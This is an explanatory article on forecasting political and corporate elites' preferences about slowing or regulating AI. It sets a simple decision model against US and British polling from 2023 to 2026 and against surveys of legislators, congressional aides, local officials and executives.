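# Predicting elite preferences over AI development when public opinion favours caution

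## What it means to predict what elites want from AI

Elite preferences over artificial intelligence (AI) are the wishes of the relatively few people whose own decisions can change how companies develop the technology or how governments regulate it. Political scientists have long studied how far governments do what majorities want, and AI governance researchers study which laws, institutions and agreements could control AI. These questions now overlap because polls in 2025 and 2026 found that most people in the United States and Britain want AI developed more slowly or regulated more strictly. Whether that happens depends on elites, whom pollsters seldom reach and who often have reasons not to share their real views.

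An elite here is someone with the power to decide what happens with AI, whatever their wealth or fame: a legislator, a senior official, a head of government, or the leader or a major funder of an AI company. The chair of a committee that can kill a bill is an elite even if few voters could name him, while a celebrated computer scientist who warns about AI on television is not, though she may influence people who are. Power also varies widely among elites. A participant in an early online debate about slowing AI judged the staff of AI companies by their "power-weighted average", and the same approach suits elites generally. If ninety junior legislators favour a pause and the leader who sets the timetable does not, a head count gives the wrong forecast.

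Elite preferences matter more because voters cannot settle the question directly. Voters choose every few years among candidates who hold positions on dozens of issues. Between elections, officials draft rules, committee chairs schedule hearings, and company chief executives, whom the public never elects, approve training runs (the costly computations that produce new models). Politicians and experts can also shift public opinion on subjects most people have thought little about.

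### Belief, preference, position and action

Arguments about what elites think of AI tend to mix up a belief about risk, a private preference, a public position and an action. A belief about risk is a factual estimate, such as a one-in-twenty chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. A private preference is what a person would choose if no audience, rival or party constrained the choice. People with the same belief can have different preferences. One minister may accept the one-in-twenty estimate and still want fast development because she expects medical cures from it, while a colleague with the same estimate wants development to stop.

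A public position is what a person says or signs where others can see it, and it may differ from what they privately prefer. When someone states a view other than their own because of what others would think or do, social scientists call this preference falsification. A revealed preference is instead inferred from what someone does, but the inference is valid only if the observer knows which options the person had. A legislator who votes for a weak AI bill, for example, may prefer weak bills or may have had no stronger one to vote for.

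In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued publicly that a slower transition to superhuman AI would be safer, and that building sooner could help to slow it because less spare computing power would be available for a sudden jump. A year later newspapers reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production, which would add to the supply of computing power. On one online forum, some readers thought he believed whatever was convenient, and others that he sincerely considered faster AI good for people now alive. One reader thought he had a lower estimate of the risk, and another that he was convinced the world would be safer if OpenAI kept its lead. These explanations concern his candour, values, beliefs and rivals respectively, and the reported fundraising is compatible with all of them.

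*What’s going on with OpenAI’s messaging*, a forum post from the same period, described the company's statements as a "tangled mess of conflicting promises", a strategy that is easier to sustain when most conversations are private. The post called for journalists to ask Altman what percentage of his workforce worked solely on long-term safety. This is a good question because it concerns an action that an outsider could in principle check.

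### A model of the decision

Suppose that a decision-maker must choose between a restrictive option and a permissive one. Give each influence on the choice a number, positive if it pushes towards restriction and negative if it pushes away:

S = P + A + R + E

P is the private preference, A is pressure from audiences (voters, donors, the party and investors), and R is the constraint that rivals impose. E is error, which includes misjudging a bill's effects, the voters or the rivals. The decision-maker chooses restriction when the sum S is above zero. Real influences do not simply add up, since a party leader's threat may have no effect on a member about to retire, but the sum is enough to show why preferences are hard to infer from conduct.

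Suppose two imaginary legislators, Ames and Boyd, are voting on a bill that would make developers prove a model safe before release. Ames privately wants the bill, so her P is +3, but her party's leaders and her largest donor oppose it, so her A is −5. Her total is −2 and she votes no. Boyd dislikes the bill, so his P is −4, but his voters mildly favour it, so his A is +2. His total is also −2 and he votes no. The roll call shows two identical votes. If the party leaders then release their members, only the donor still weighs on Ames and her A rises to −1. Her total becomes +2 and she switches to yes, while Boyd's total stays the same. A forecaster who had treated the votes as preferences would have expected both to keep voting no.

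Rivalry can make people's actions an equally poor guide to their preferences. Katja Grace's 2022 essay for the research group AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, illustrates this with some simple games. In one, a classic arms race, two players hold ten units each, and building a weapon uses up one unit. If only one player builds, that player takes everything the other has, for a net gain of nine units, and the other loses all ten. If both build, each loses the one unit spent, and if neither builds, nothing changes. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does.

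Grace then changed the game to resemble a race for dangerous AI, by adding a chance that any building destroys everything both players own. If that chance is one half, building alone yields −1 on average, both building yields −6 each, and abstaining while the other builds still yields −10. The best move is now to copy the other player. If p is the chance of destruction, building alone yields 9 − 20p, which falls below zero once p passes 0.45. Building against a builder yields −1 − 10p, which is better than −10 as long as p stays under 0.9. Grace stressed that the payoffs are invented, so the pattern matters, but the specific thresholds carry no information about real AI. Between the two thresholds, a company leader would most like nobody to build, but will build if she expects her rival to. We can then infer from her conduct what she expects her rival to do, but very little about her private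 preference.

Below the lower threshold, a leader would build even if the rival abstained. So two executives with the same values can behave differently because one estimates p at 0.3 and the other at 0.6. Some executives and officials also fear an authoritarian government with the most advanced AI more than they fear the AI itself. The game leaves out this danger, which makes abstaining look even worse to them.

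### Three levels of caution, and how much they weigh

"Caution" covers three demands. The first is to regulate AI, with rules on testing, disclosure or liability, while development continues. The second is to slow or pause development. The third is to prohibit some of it, such as systems that would surpass people at nearly everything. Each can be binding or voluntary. Binding restraint is a limit on AI development that carries a penalty for breach, unlike a pledge or a voluntary accord. An executive who signs a pledge gives up less than one who backs a law with fines.

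The middle demand, slowing AI, is the hardest to define. Grace used "slowing" to cover a general loss of speed, a shift of effort from riskier work to safer work, and a halt to whole categories of work until researchers can be confident of their safety. Such a halt could become permanent if a system turned out to be inherently unsafe. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that slowing AI should mean reducing the rate at which the world's peak or average AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. He thought many of Grace's arguments were about AI policy in general. A legislator who supports safety tests before release would be slowing AI on Grace's definition, but on Brundage's only if the tests delay research as well as sales.

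Survey answers also depend on what is being demanded. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 72% of American voters surveyed in July 2023 favoured slowing AI down. The institute's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes, International Standards* puts support at 58% for thorough federal regulation and about half for a legally mandated pause. Slowing down in general was more popular than either of two measures that might achieve it. Elites can exploit this vagueness. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of large technology companies, told Vox in 2023 that OpenAI always limited its calls for regulation to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) or to models above some threshold, which left out everything the company was already selling.

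Salience is how much an issue affects how people vote or act, as distinct from the opinion they give when asked. A common way to gauge it is Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country, which AI Impacts cites in its review of AI polling. In the model above, salience determines the size of A. A legislator who defies 70% of voters on an issue that decides almost nobody's vote runs less risk than one who defies a 20% minority who vote on little else. Low salience also makes poll answers less firm, because people who have never considered a subject tend to form an opinion on the spot, and the wording of the question then strongly influences their answer.

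### Where the question came from

When Grace published her essay in December 2022, people worried about AI had mostly treated slowing it as hopeless or improper. Commenters on the essay soon turned to whether anyone in power would want to slow it. One argued that nobody knew what policymakers or the electorate wanted, and that relations between the two were changing so quickly that past behaviour was a poor guide. This commenter had gathered impressions from Uber drivers and social media, and admitted that this was a terrible sample. The commenter guessed that measures to slow or heavily regulate AI were already popular with voters and would be reasonably popular with policymakers, whose preferences would lag behind the electorate's for a while.

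Another participant thought policymakers and the scientific community were the obstacle. The public seemed less worried about AI than about climate change or nuclear war, and those worries had not eliminated fossil fuels or nuclear arsenals. As evidence, this participant recalled that President Obama, near the end of his term, had asked his scientific advisers about Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of machines far cleverer than people, and had concluded that the threat was not immediate enough to need attention. The participant argued that officials, academics and journalists will put economic growth and national security first if they regard a public fear as confused and politically weak. Others objected that public feeling had slowed genetically modified crops and nuclear power even though it was not especially strong.

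Both sides agreed that policymakers were not yet persuaded. The first account expected voters to persuade them, while the second expected this to take a change of mind among experts or a dramatic advance in AI. The first account predicts responsiveness, meaning that policy changes because public opinion changed. This is a stronger claim than congruence, which requires only that policy match what a majority wants, whatever the cause. For example, a government might restrict AI for military reasons and happen to please most voters. The clearest test would be several years in which the public stayed worried and expert opinion did not change, but AI has kept advancing, and each advance may change the views of voters, experts and officials together. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he expected far greater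 political momentum for safety measures once AI was visibly speeding up technological and economic change. If he is right, voters' opinion today is a poor guide to what officials will do then.

On 24 December 2022, a reader called Sharmake commented on *Let's think about slowing down AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sharmake asked how popular a slowdown was, how much the government wanted one, and how hard AI companies would lobby against it. Sharmake also asked for a poll on the first question and suggested trying several framings. Pollsters did this within months. The other two questions concern elites, and pollsters could not answer them with ordinary polls.

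The best-known early statement of the problem came in August 2023, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discussed the AI Policy Institute's survey in his newsletter. Vox reported that he saw "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion", with ordinary people much more cautious about the technology. But the survey questioned only voters, and measuring an elite-public gap requires both groups' answers to the same question at about the same time. The evidence about elites came from their public positions. Altman had told the *Atlantic* that citizens of democracies should cheer for OpenAI's success over that of authoritarian governments, and Brad Smith of Microsoft had argued that a slowdown would let China race ahead. Executives with products to sell might say such things whatever they privately wanted. Clark's remark still deserves some weight as testimony,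 because he was himself an elite by the definition above and well placed to know his peers' opinions. AI Impacts describes the institute, which commissioned the poll, as a pro-caution advocacy organisation.

Another prediction came from the forum argument about Altman in early 2024. One commenter claimed that large majorities of both the public and the intellectual elite would endorse being "very very cautious" with any technology that carried a 1% chance of human extinction. A second commenter replied that the phrase was too vague to settle anything, because it could mean regulating AI, which Altman also favoured, or shutting the field down, which most people would probably oppose once they had heard about the benefits. This commenter expected elites who understood both the risks and the benefits to prefer proceeding cautiously to stopping or pausing for many years, since governments that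 had taken expert advice were pursuing innovation and safety regulation together.

The commenter also warned that survey answers are a poor guide to what people want, since many who tell pollsters they distrust genetically modified food eat it without concern. Government policy is also an unreliable guide, because it reflects party pressure, lobbying and fear of foreign rivals as well as ministers' preferences. A government that regulates lightly may contain ministers who would rather pause. The prediction is still useful because it specifies a level of caution. It would be wrong if well-informed elites, asked in private, favoured a long pause, or if they wanted neither a pause nor regulation.

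## What the public wants, and how firmly

We can only say that elites are less cautious than the public if we know what the public wants. In American polls, most respondents want more regulation of AI and think it is moving too fast, but very few want it stopped altogether.

### Regulation, pace and prohibition

Regulation has the widest support. In a survey that ended on 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults whether AI should be more or less regulated. Of these, 48% said "much more" and 27% said "somewhat more", while 9% wanted no change, 4% wanted less regulation and 11% were not sure. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, also found very strong support for monitoring the most powerful systems.

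Support is broad in other countries too. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Agreement that AI requires regulation was strongest in China, Britain and the United States. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier surveys, reports that British support for regulation had already risen from 66% in 2020 to 80% in 2022.

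People who want regulation don't agree on who should do it. When Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A month later, 63% of voters told Fox News (2026) that they lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. A bill that creates a federal AI regulator could therefore lose the support of some people who want AI regulated.

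Pollsters usually measure concern about speed by asking whether AI is moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked American adults this question in late September 2026, and the Los Angeles Times reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives figures for February, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the exact percentages from the January Fox poll.

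| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 59% | 33% | 6% | none reported |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | none reported |

When people can answer "not sure", the "too fast" share hardly changes, but the "about right" share is much smaller. Some of those who say "about right" may therefore have no opinion, while those who say "too fast" seem to mean it. The comparison is rough because the polls took place months apart and Fox asked about the use of AI, not its development.

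It is less clear whether the parties are drawing apart. In a poll for the *Economist* that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the September AP-NORC poll, the share was about three-quarters among Democrats but about half among Republicans. President Trump had by then come out against slowing AI, which may have swayed some Republicans. The difference between the June and September figures may also come partly from the pollsters' methods. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that opinions on AI did not closely follow partisanship.

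People can also say AI is developing "too fast" without supporting a policy to slow it. Short and Casper, in *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), came closer to measuring support for a policy. In March 2025 they asked 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 proposals for regulating AI. Majorities supported 17 of them, and support for labelling AI-generated content averaged 91%. The exception was slowing the overall pace of AI development, at 38%. With 300 respondents, random sampling error is about five or six percentage points either way, so it is unlikely to have hidden a majority. A more serious weakness is that these were working adults in three Democratic-leaning states, questioned a year before the polls in the table.

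The result still fits a pattern from 2023, when more voters favoured slowing AI in general than favoured a legally mandated pause. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still doubt that the government could slow it competently, or may prefer rules against particular harms.

Support is weakest for stopping AI. The CBS respondents wanted development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop, because most expected medical and scientific breakthroughs and thought the country needed AI to compete. Opinion on prohibiting only the most advanced systems is harder to read. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans about AI that equals or surpasses human experts. A majority considered its benefits a good reason to develop it, and a majority also considered its risks a good reason not to, so at least some people must have found both arguments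 persuasive. Just under half could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, which suggests that many had not thought much about such systems before the interview.

### How wording and sponsors change the answer

The two Fox polls show how much wording matters, since the same two firms, one Democratic and one Republican, ran both within six weeks. In December, eight in ten voters chose a careful approach that manages AI's risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In January, 59% said the use of AI was moving too quickly, so about a fifth of voters seem to want care without thinking AI is currently going too fast. Only 6% said AI was moving too slowly, but two in ten had chosen rapid development in December, when the question gave competition with China as a reason.

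Even the age pattern reversed. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to prefer the careful approach, but in January they were less likely to say that AI was moving too fast. Different questions and the larger sampling error for subgroups may explain the reversal, but either way, one poll is not enough to show that young voters are more cautious.

Support for caution is even higher when a question presents caution as getting AI right than when it asks only about speed. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports on an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid progress despite mistakes, which few people will endorse. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites earlier research that found a similar effect, with support rising once people heard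 about specific risks such as surveillance or discrimination by automated systems.

Academic questionnaires also have problems. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI with three statements, one of which opposed regulation that slows AI. This guards against people who agree with whatever they read. The study's scale for banning advanced AI had no such check, and it averaged answers about three bans: on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such systems, and on sentient machines. A respondent who strongly supports banning superhuman AI, strongly opposes banning the data centres and has no opinion about banning sentient machines would get the same middling score as someone indifferent to all three.

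Interest groups commission polls too, and their choice of question can matter more than the quality of their sample. The clearest case is the proposal to stop American states from passing their own AI laws. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), commissioned by a technology industry group, found that 75% of 1,978 registered voters wanted a single national AI policy. Two weeks later, Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reported on a survey of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a campaign group opposed to the proposal. It found that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to fight Republican efforts to block state laws.

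In April 2026, YouGov asked about the proposal without such a sponsor and without naming a party, and found that 31% supported the federal government blocking state AI laws, 40% opposed this and 30% were not sure. TechNet's wording left out what the states would lose, while Demand Progress's question presented the issue as a dispute between parties. A congressional aide who read only one of these commissioned polls would think the public had made up its mind, when nearly a third were unsure.

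Answers about trust depend just as much on what the question asks. In the Demand Progress survey, between 8% and 18% of each political group trusted companies to make safety enough of a priority. *AI Governance*, a survey by the policy group Fathom, found 61% trust in technology companies when it asked who should lead and govern the transition to AI, compared with 37% for elected officials. Someone might trust companies to understand AI but not to put safety before profit.

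Poll sponsorship makes less difference to answers about the pace of AI development. In the 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, 72% wanted to slow AI down and, according to Vox, only 8% wanted to speed it up. In May 2026, YouGov found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast and 2% thought it was moving too slowly. The institute's result was therefore probably not due to its sponsorship.

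### What people would give up

Opponents of a slowdown most often object that the United States would lose ground to China, and the public takes this concern seriously. The CBS survey found that Americans wanted AI to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. These wishes are compatible if China slows down too, or if America's lead is large enough for it to slow down and stay ahead. Otherwise they conflict, and the survey does not show which one people would give up.

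An international agreement would be the obvious way to satisfy both, but it is unclear whether Americans want one. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents in five of the seven countries they surveyed preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation.

Competing with China ranks lower when people rate each priority separately. About eight in ten of the AP-NORC respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. But separate ratings don't make respondents choose between goals, since they can call all of them extremely important.

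In Lundgren and Tallberg's main experiment, each respondent saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature affects people's choices when they must weigh it against the others. Respondents picked proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation (roughly 56% against 44%). This was about four times the effect of either of the other features.

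The 56 to 44 split is much closer than the result of the Fox poll, in which eight in ten preferred care. Part of the difference comes from the method, because someone who prefers safety will sometimes choose an innovation proposal for its other features. The figure also averages seven countries, and the preference for safety was stronger in Britain, Germany and the United States than in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment still suggests that safety is a priority for the public, though people will trade it against other priorities.

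In the same study, Lundgren and Tallberg looked separately at respondents who had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job. This group also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else did. Most of these people are not elites in the sense used here, since a well-paid dentist, for example, has no power over legislation. But legislators and executives mostly come from the same social group, so the result gives some reason to expect them to be a little less cautious than the public.

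### How much AI weighs with voters

Few Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In July 2026 Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and let them answer in their own words. Fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lists the figure as 1% in August and September. In September 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 13% the cost of living. Gallup may have counted some worries about AI under unemployment, but only 1% mentioned that.

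Voters gave similar accounts of the November 2026 midterm elections. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten considered the economy the most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quotes the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, as saying that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

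*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that over half of voters in the network's exit polls called AI data centres a major factor in their vote. This can be true despite the apparent conflict with Cygnal, because a voter can call several issues major factors but only one the most important. AI could matter somewhat to most voters and still decide very few votes.

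Data centres also raise concerns that have little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. In one poll that RealClearPolling summarised, 29% were most worried about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses as AI improves. Opposition to data centres is still connected to views of AI, since the voters CBS polled who expected AI to do more harm than good were the ones who opposed a data centre in their community. Mills quotes a campaign adviser who had heard voters complain less about anything specific AI was doing than about a world moving faster and slipping out of their control.

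Questions that ask people to predict their own votes tend to make an issue look more important than it is. Demand Progress's pollster asked how voters would react if a Democratic member of Congress backed a ban on state AI laws, and 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said it would put them off. They had no other information about the member. In a real election they would also know the candidate's party and positions on prices and immigration, and most would probably vote as they usually do.

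### Are survey answers cheap?

The forum commenter who doubted the demand for a long pause pointed out that people tell pollsters they distrust genetically modified food and then eat it. If opinions on AI are like this, an elite can safely ignore them. Some evidence supports this comparison. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), based on a British survey of 2,000 people in April, found that 48% said they would rather avoid technologies based on AI, but 43% said they would use AI in the future and only 26% said they would not. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of US adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025.

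The usual reply is that people can use a product and also vote to restrict it. A woman may drive to work every day and still vote to close the city centre to cars, because leaving her own car at home would not clear the streets the way a law that applied to everyone would. Similarly, someone who refuses to use a chatbot gives up its benefits without slowing AI. Use is also a poor guide to preference when people have little choice, as when an employer requires AI or a search engine adds it to every result.

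Americans seem to judge AI differently as consumers and as citizens. Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, from November 2025, reports that 50% of voters considered AI a good thing in their daily lives, but only 37% considered it good for society. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Americans using AI more while their opinion of it got worse, so growing use doesn't mean that people are unworried. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* likewise found that people felt more knowledgeable about AI than in 2024 but were more likely to think it did more harm than good.

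The reply answers the charge of hypocrisy, but people may still drop a demand once they learn what they would have to give up for it. Fathom thinks ordinary polls mostly find easy agreement because they don't ask people to make that trade-off. In its own survey, the heaviest users of AI split 52 to 46 on whether AI companies should have to contribute to public benefit. If slowing AI meant losing a tool that people used at work every day, support for slowing it might well fall.

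Local votes on data centres are a better test because their results have consequences. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 in November 2026, even though many people thought data centres would be good for local tax revenue. But the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. A town that keeps a data centre out may also just move it to another town. The votes show that people will act against AI's local harms, but they are weaker evidence that people would accept a national sacrifice to slow AI down.

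### What a decision-maker could conclude

Going by these polls, a legislator could support testing, labelling or disclosure rules with little fear of the voters in either party. Opposing all new regulation would put her with a small minority. Supporting a bill to slow AI would be riskier. Most of her voters think AI is moving too fast, but nobody has shown that most would support a particular law to slow it, and an opponent would say that the law helps China. A permanent ban on all AI development would be unpopular.

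She could also conclude that doing nothing is fairly safe for now. Voters' pressure on her (part of A in the decision model above) favours restriction but is weak, so a large donor or a party leader could outweigh it. That pressure is stronger if a company wants to build a data centre in her district. A company leader has still more freedom. Eight in ten voters want AI developed carefully, and he can promise that without agreeing to slow down. Because AI use is growing, he also has little reason to fear that worried customers will leave.

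AI may not remain a low priority for voters. About four in ten AP-NORC respondents trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better at handling it. A party that took up the issue convincingly could therefore win over voters whom nobody currently represents. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where opinion has reacted strongly to perceived risks and prominent events. An AI accident that harmed many people could make the issue decisive within weeks, and legislators would then have to defend votes they cast when few people were paying attention.

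## What officials, staff, executives and researchers say in surveys

The simplest way to find out whether elites share the public's caution about AI is to ask them, and several organisations have done so since 2022. Most respondents were close to power but held little themselves, such as local councillors, congressional aides, managers in ordinary companies and university researchers. How much their answers reveal about the actual decision-makers depends on how they were selected and which questions the pollsters asked.

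### Finding an elite and getting answers

Pollsters can survey the public by drawing addresses at random from a list that covers nearly every household. To survey an elite, they must first decide who belongs to it and then build their own list, called a sampling frame. *Why do opinion leaders misjudge public attitudes* (2019), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes how researchers did this for a 2018 survey of American foreign policy leaders. They took most names from a professional directory, added scholars from think tanks and universities, and sent several reminders over the summer. Think-tank staff and academics were overrepresented, with 181 and 212 respondents, while congressional staff and executive branch officials had become harder to recruit since 2014. Many of the scholars had once served in government, but people currently in office are still the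 least represented in surveys like this.

Politicians are especially reluctant to take part in surveys. *Surveying individual political elites* (2018) says this is partly because they are used to being important individuals with their own story and dislike becoming an anonymous number in an average. Response rates among members of parliament are low and seem to have fallen.

Even experts with no office to protect can be hard to recruit for surveys. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) drew its experts from a list of authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences. Pew Research Center, which ran the survey, found email addresses for 7,933 of them and wrote to the first 600 in August 2024. So few replied that Pew paused until the university term had started, rewrote the invitation and tested the effect of a $25 gift card, which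 it then offered to everyone. By the end of October, 1,013 experts had completed the survey, about 13% of the 7,933.

A low response rate doesn't by itself make a survey unreliable. Pew's survey of the public had a cumulative response rate of 3%, counting everyone who had refused to join its panel or had dropped out. But Pew knows the make-up of the American population and can give more weight to groups that answered less often. Nobody has equivalent figures for AI experts, so Pew left their answers unweighted and cautions that the results represent only the experts who replied.

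Pollsters can more easily correct for differences in gender and party when they survey legislators, because this information is public for every member. Interest in the subject is harder to correct for, since legislators who complete a questionnaire about AI probably care more about AI than those who don't.

An assistant may complete a survey meant for an official. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, note that researchers can be more certain of who is answering when they interview in person. Other pollsters survey staff openly, but headlines then tend to attribute the answers to the officials. Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation*, for example, reports a survey of senior congressional staff. Aides know their member's position better than any outsider does, but they may give a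 pollster that position, their own opinion, or whatever the office has agreed to say in public.

### Legislators, officials and their aides

Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) is one of the few surveys to ask members of a national parliament about AI. YouGov interviewed 108 of the 650 British MPs online between 3 and 31 May 2023, and 44% were optimistic about AI. Sampling error is about nine percentage points either way, so the true share could have been anything from about a third to just over half. Only 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society, which suggests that many MPs' opinions on AI were as unsettled as those of voters. About half the members of the House changed at the general election of July 2024.

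Local officials' opinions on AI can change quickly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports two surveys that put the same questions to random samples of elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The nonprofit CivicPulse drew the samples and received 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. A change in the party mix cannot explain the overall rise, because the second sample contained slightly more Republicans.

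Over the same year, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Republicans and Democrats expected broadly similar harms and benefits from AI, but Democrats were much keener on regulating it, so pessimism alone may not explain the demand for regulation.

Hatz and colleagues also asked officials which of 15 federal policies would benefit the country. Across the two waves, 80% favoured stricter data privacy rules and 72% favoured regulation to make sure AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. None of the 15 was a measure to slow or pause AI development. More officials opposed than supported the only ban on the list, which covered law enforcement's use of facial recognition. The pattern resembles public opinion, with strong support for rules and much less for bans.

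These officials had little reason to weigh the downsides of regulation, since most thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. About half felt too poorly informed to make such decisions. Few of them count as elites in the sense used here. Hatz and colleagues point out that local policy can still shape policy at higher levels of government, as when Seattle's AI guidelines influenced Washington State law.

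A much more recent survey covers federal policymakers. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) draws on 2,060 responses collected between 3 February and 20 April 2026. Penta is a consultancy that advises companies on Washington. Respondents picked the three areas in greatest need of additional federal regulation. AI came first with 51%, ahead of cryptocurrencies (34%), healthcare costs (27%) and social media (22%).

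Congress has 535 voting members, so at least 74% of those 2,060 people were not voting members. Penta Group describes them as policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, along with "key opinion formers". A ranking is also a poor measure of how much regulation someone wants. A staff member who thinks the federal government regulates almost everything too heavily can still put AI in the top three, because so few rules apply specifically to it. The question was about regulation, so the answers don't show that policymakers consider AI a more serious problem than healthcare costs.

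According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, six in ten respondents to the same survey used AI at least once a day, and 27% said it informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% to 57%) and less likely to avoid it entirely in their work (5% to 13%). Regular use may make policymakers less inclined to restrict AI, or party may explain both their use of AI and their opinions on it, and a single survey is not enough to tell which.

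HillFaith, a website for congressional staff, reports in *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* that 57% of aides in CNCT's Capitol Pulse survey wanted a combination of federal and state AI regulation. Another 37% wanted only federal regulation, the approach President Trump was promoting. Support for the combination was almost identical among Republican aides (57.5%) and Democratic aides (57%). If the result is right, many Republican aides disagreed with their president on a question he had made a priority.

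The details are open to doubt because HillFaith gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the question. It reports that Republican women were the strongest supporters of the mix, at 77%, while Democratic men were above their party's average. Sex may affect support in opposite directions in the two parties, but patterns like this also arise by chance in small subgroups.

In another Capitol Pulse result, large majorities of both Republican and Democratic aides preferred government to private industry as the regulator of AI. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* gives support for government as 77% among Republican aides, 96% among Democratic aides and 86% overall. But support was 88% among aides over 30 and 94% among younger ones, and the overall figure cannot be lower than both. The 86% appears to be the midpoint between the two parties,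 not the share of all respondents.

The Capitol Pulse survey of aides is hard to compare with the December Fox poll of voters, because Fox offered four answers and Capitol Pulse seems to have offered two. In the Fox poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, which might make aides look keener on government than voters are. But voters who distrust both Congress and the president had an obvious reason to pick industry from the longer list.

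The larger problem is that most of these questions are about who should regulate AI, so the answers reveal little about how cautious respondents are. Two aides might both want only federal rules, one because a national law could be strict and cover every company, the other because it would override the strict laws some states have passed. To learn whether aides want AI slowed, pollsters would have to ask them about its pace, as they now regularly ask the public.

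### Company leaders and investors

In a survey by the nonprofit Just Capital, 93% of corporate leaders, 80% of investors and 58% of the American public thought AI would be a net positive for society, Quartz reports. Majorities of all three groups named safety and security as a top priority. Most of the corporate leaders said their companies planned to spend 1% to 5% of their AI budgets on safety, but investors and the public wanted more than 5%.

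The groups were answering different questions, so the difference in their answers may not reflect an elite-public gap in preferences. Executives reported what they planned to do, and the others said what they would like companies to do. Suppose an executive would prefer to spend 8% but plans to spend 3% because she expects her competitors to spend 2% and undercut her. She tells the pollster 3%. Her answer combines her private preference with the constraint from rivals (P and R in the decision model above), while a member of the public can answer from preference alone.

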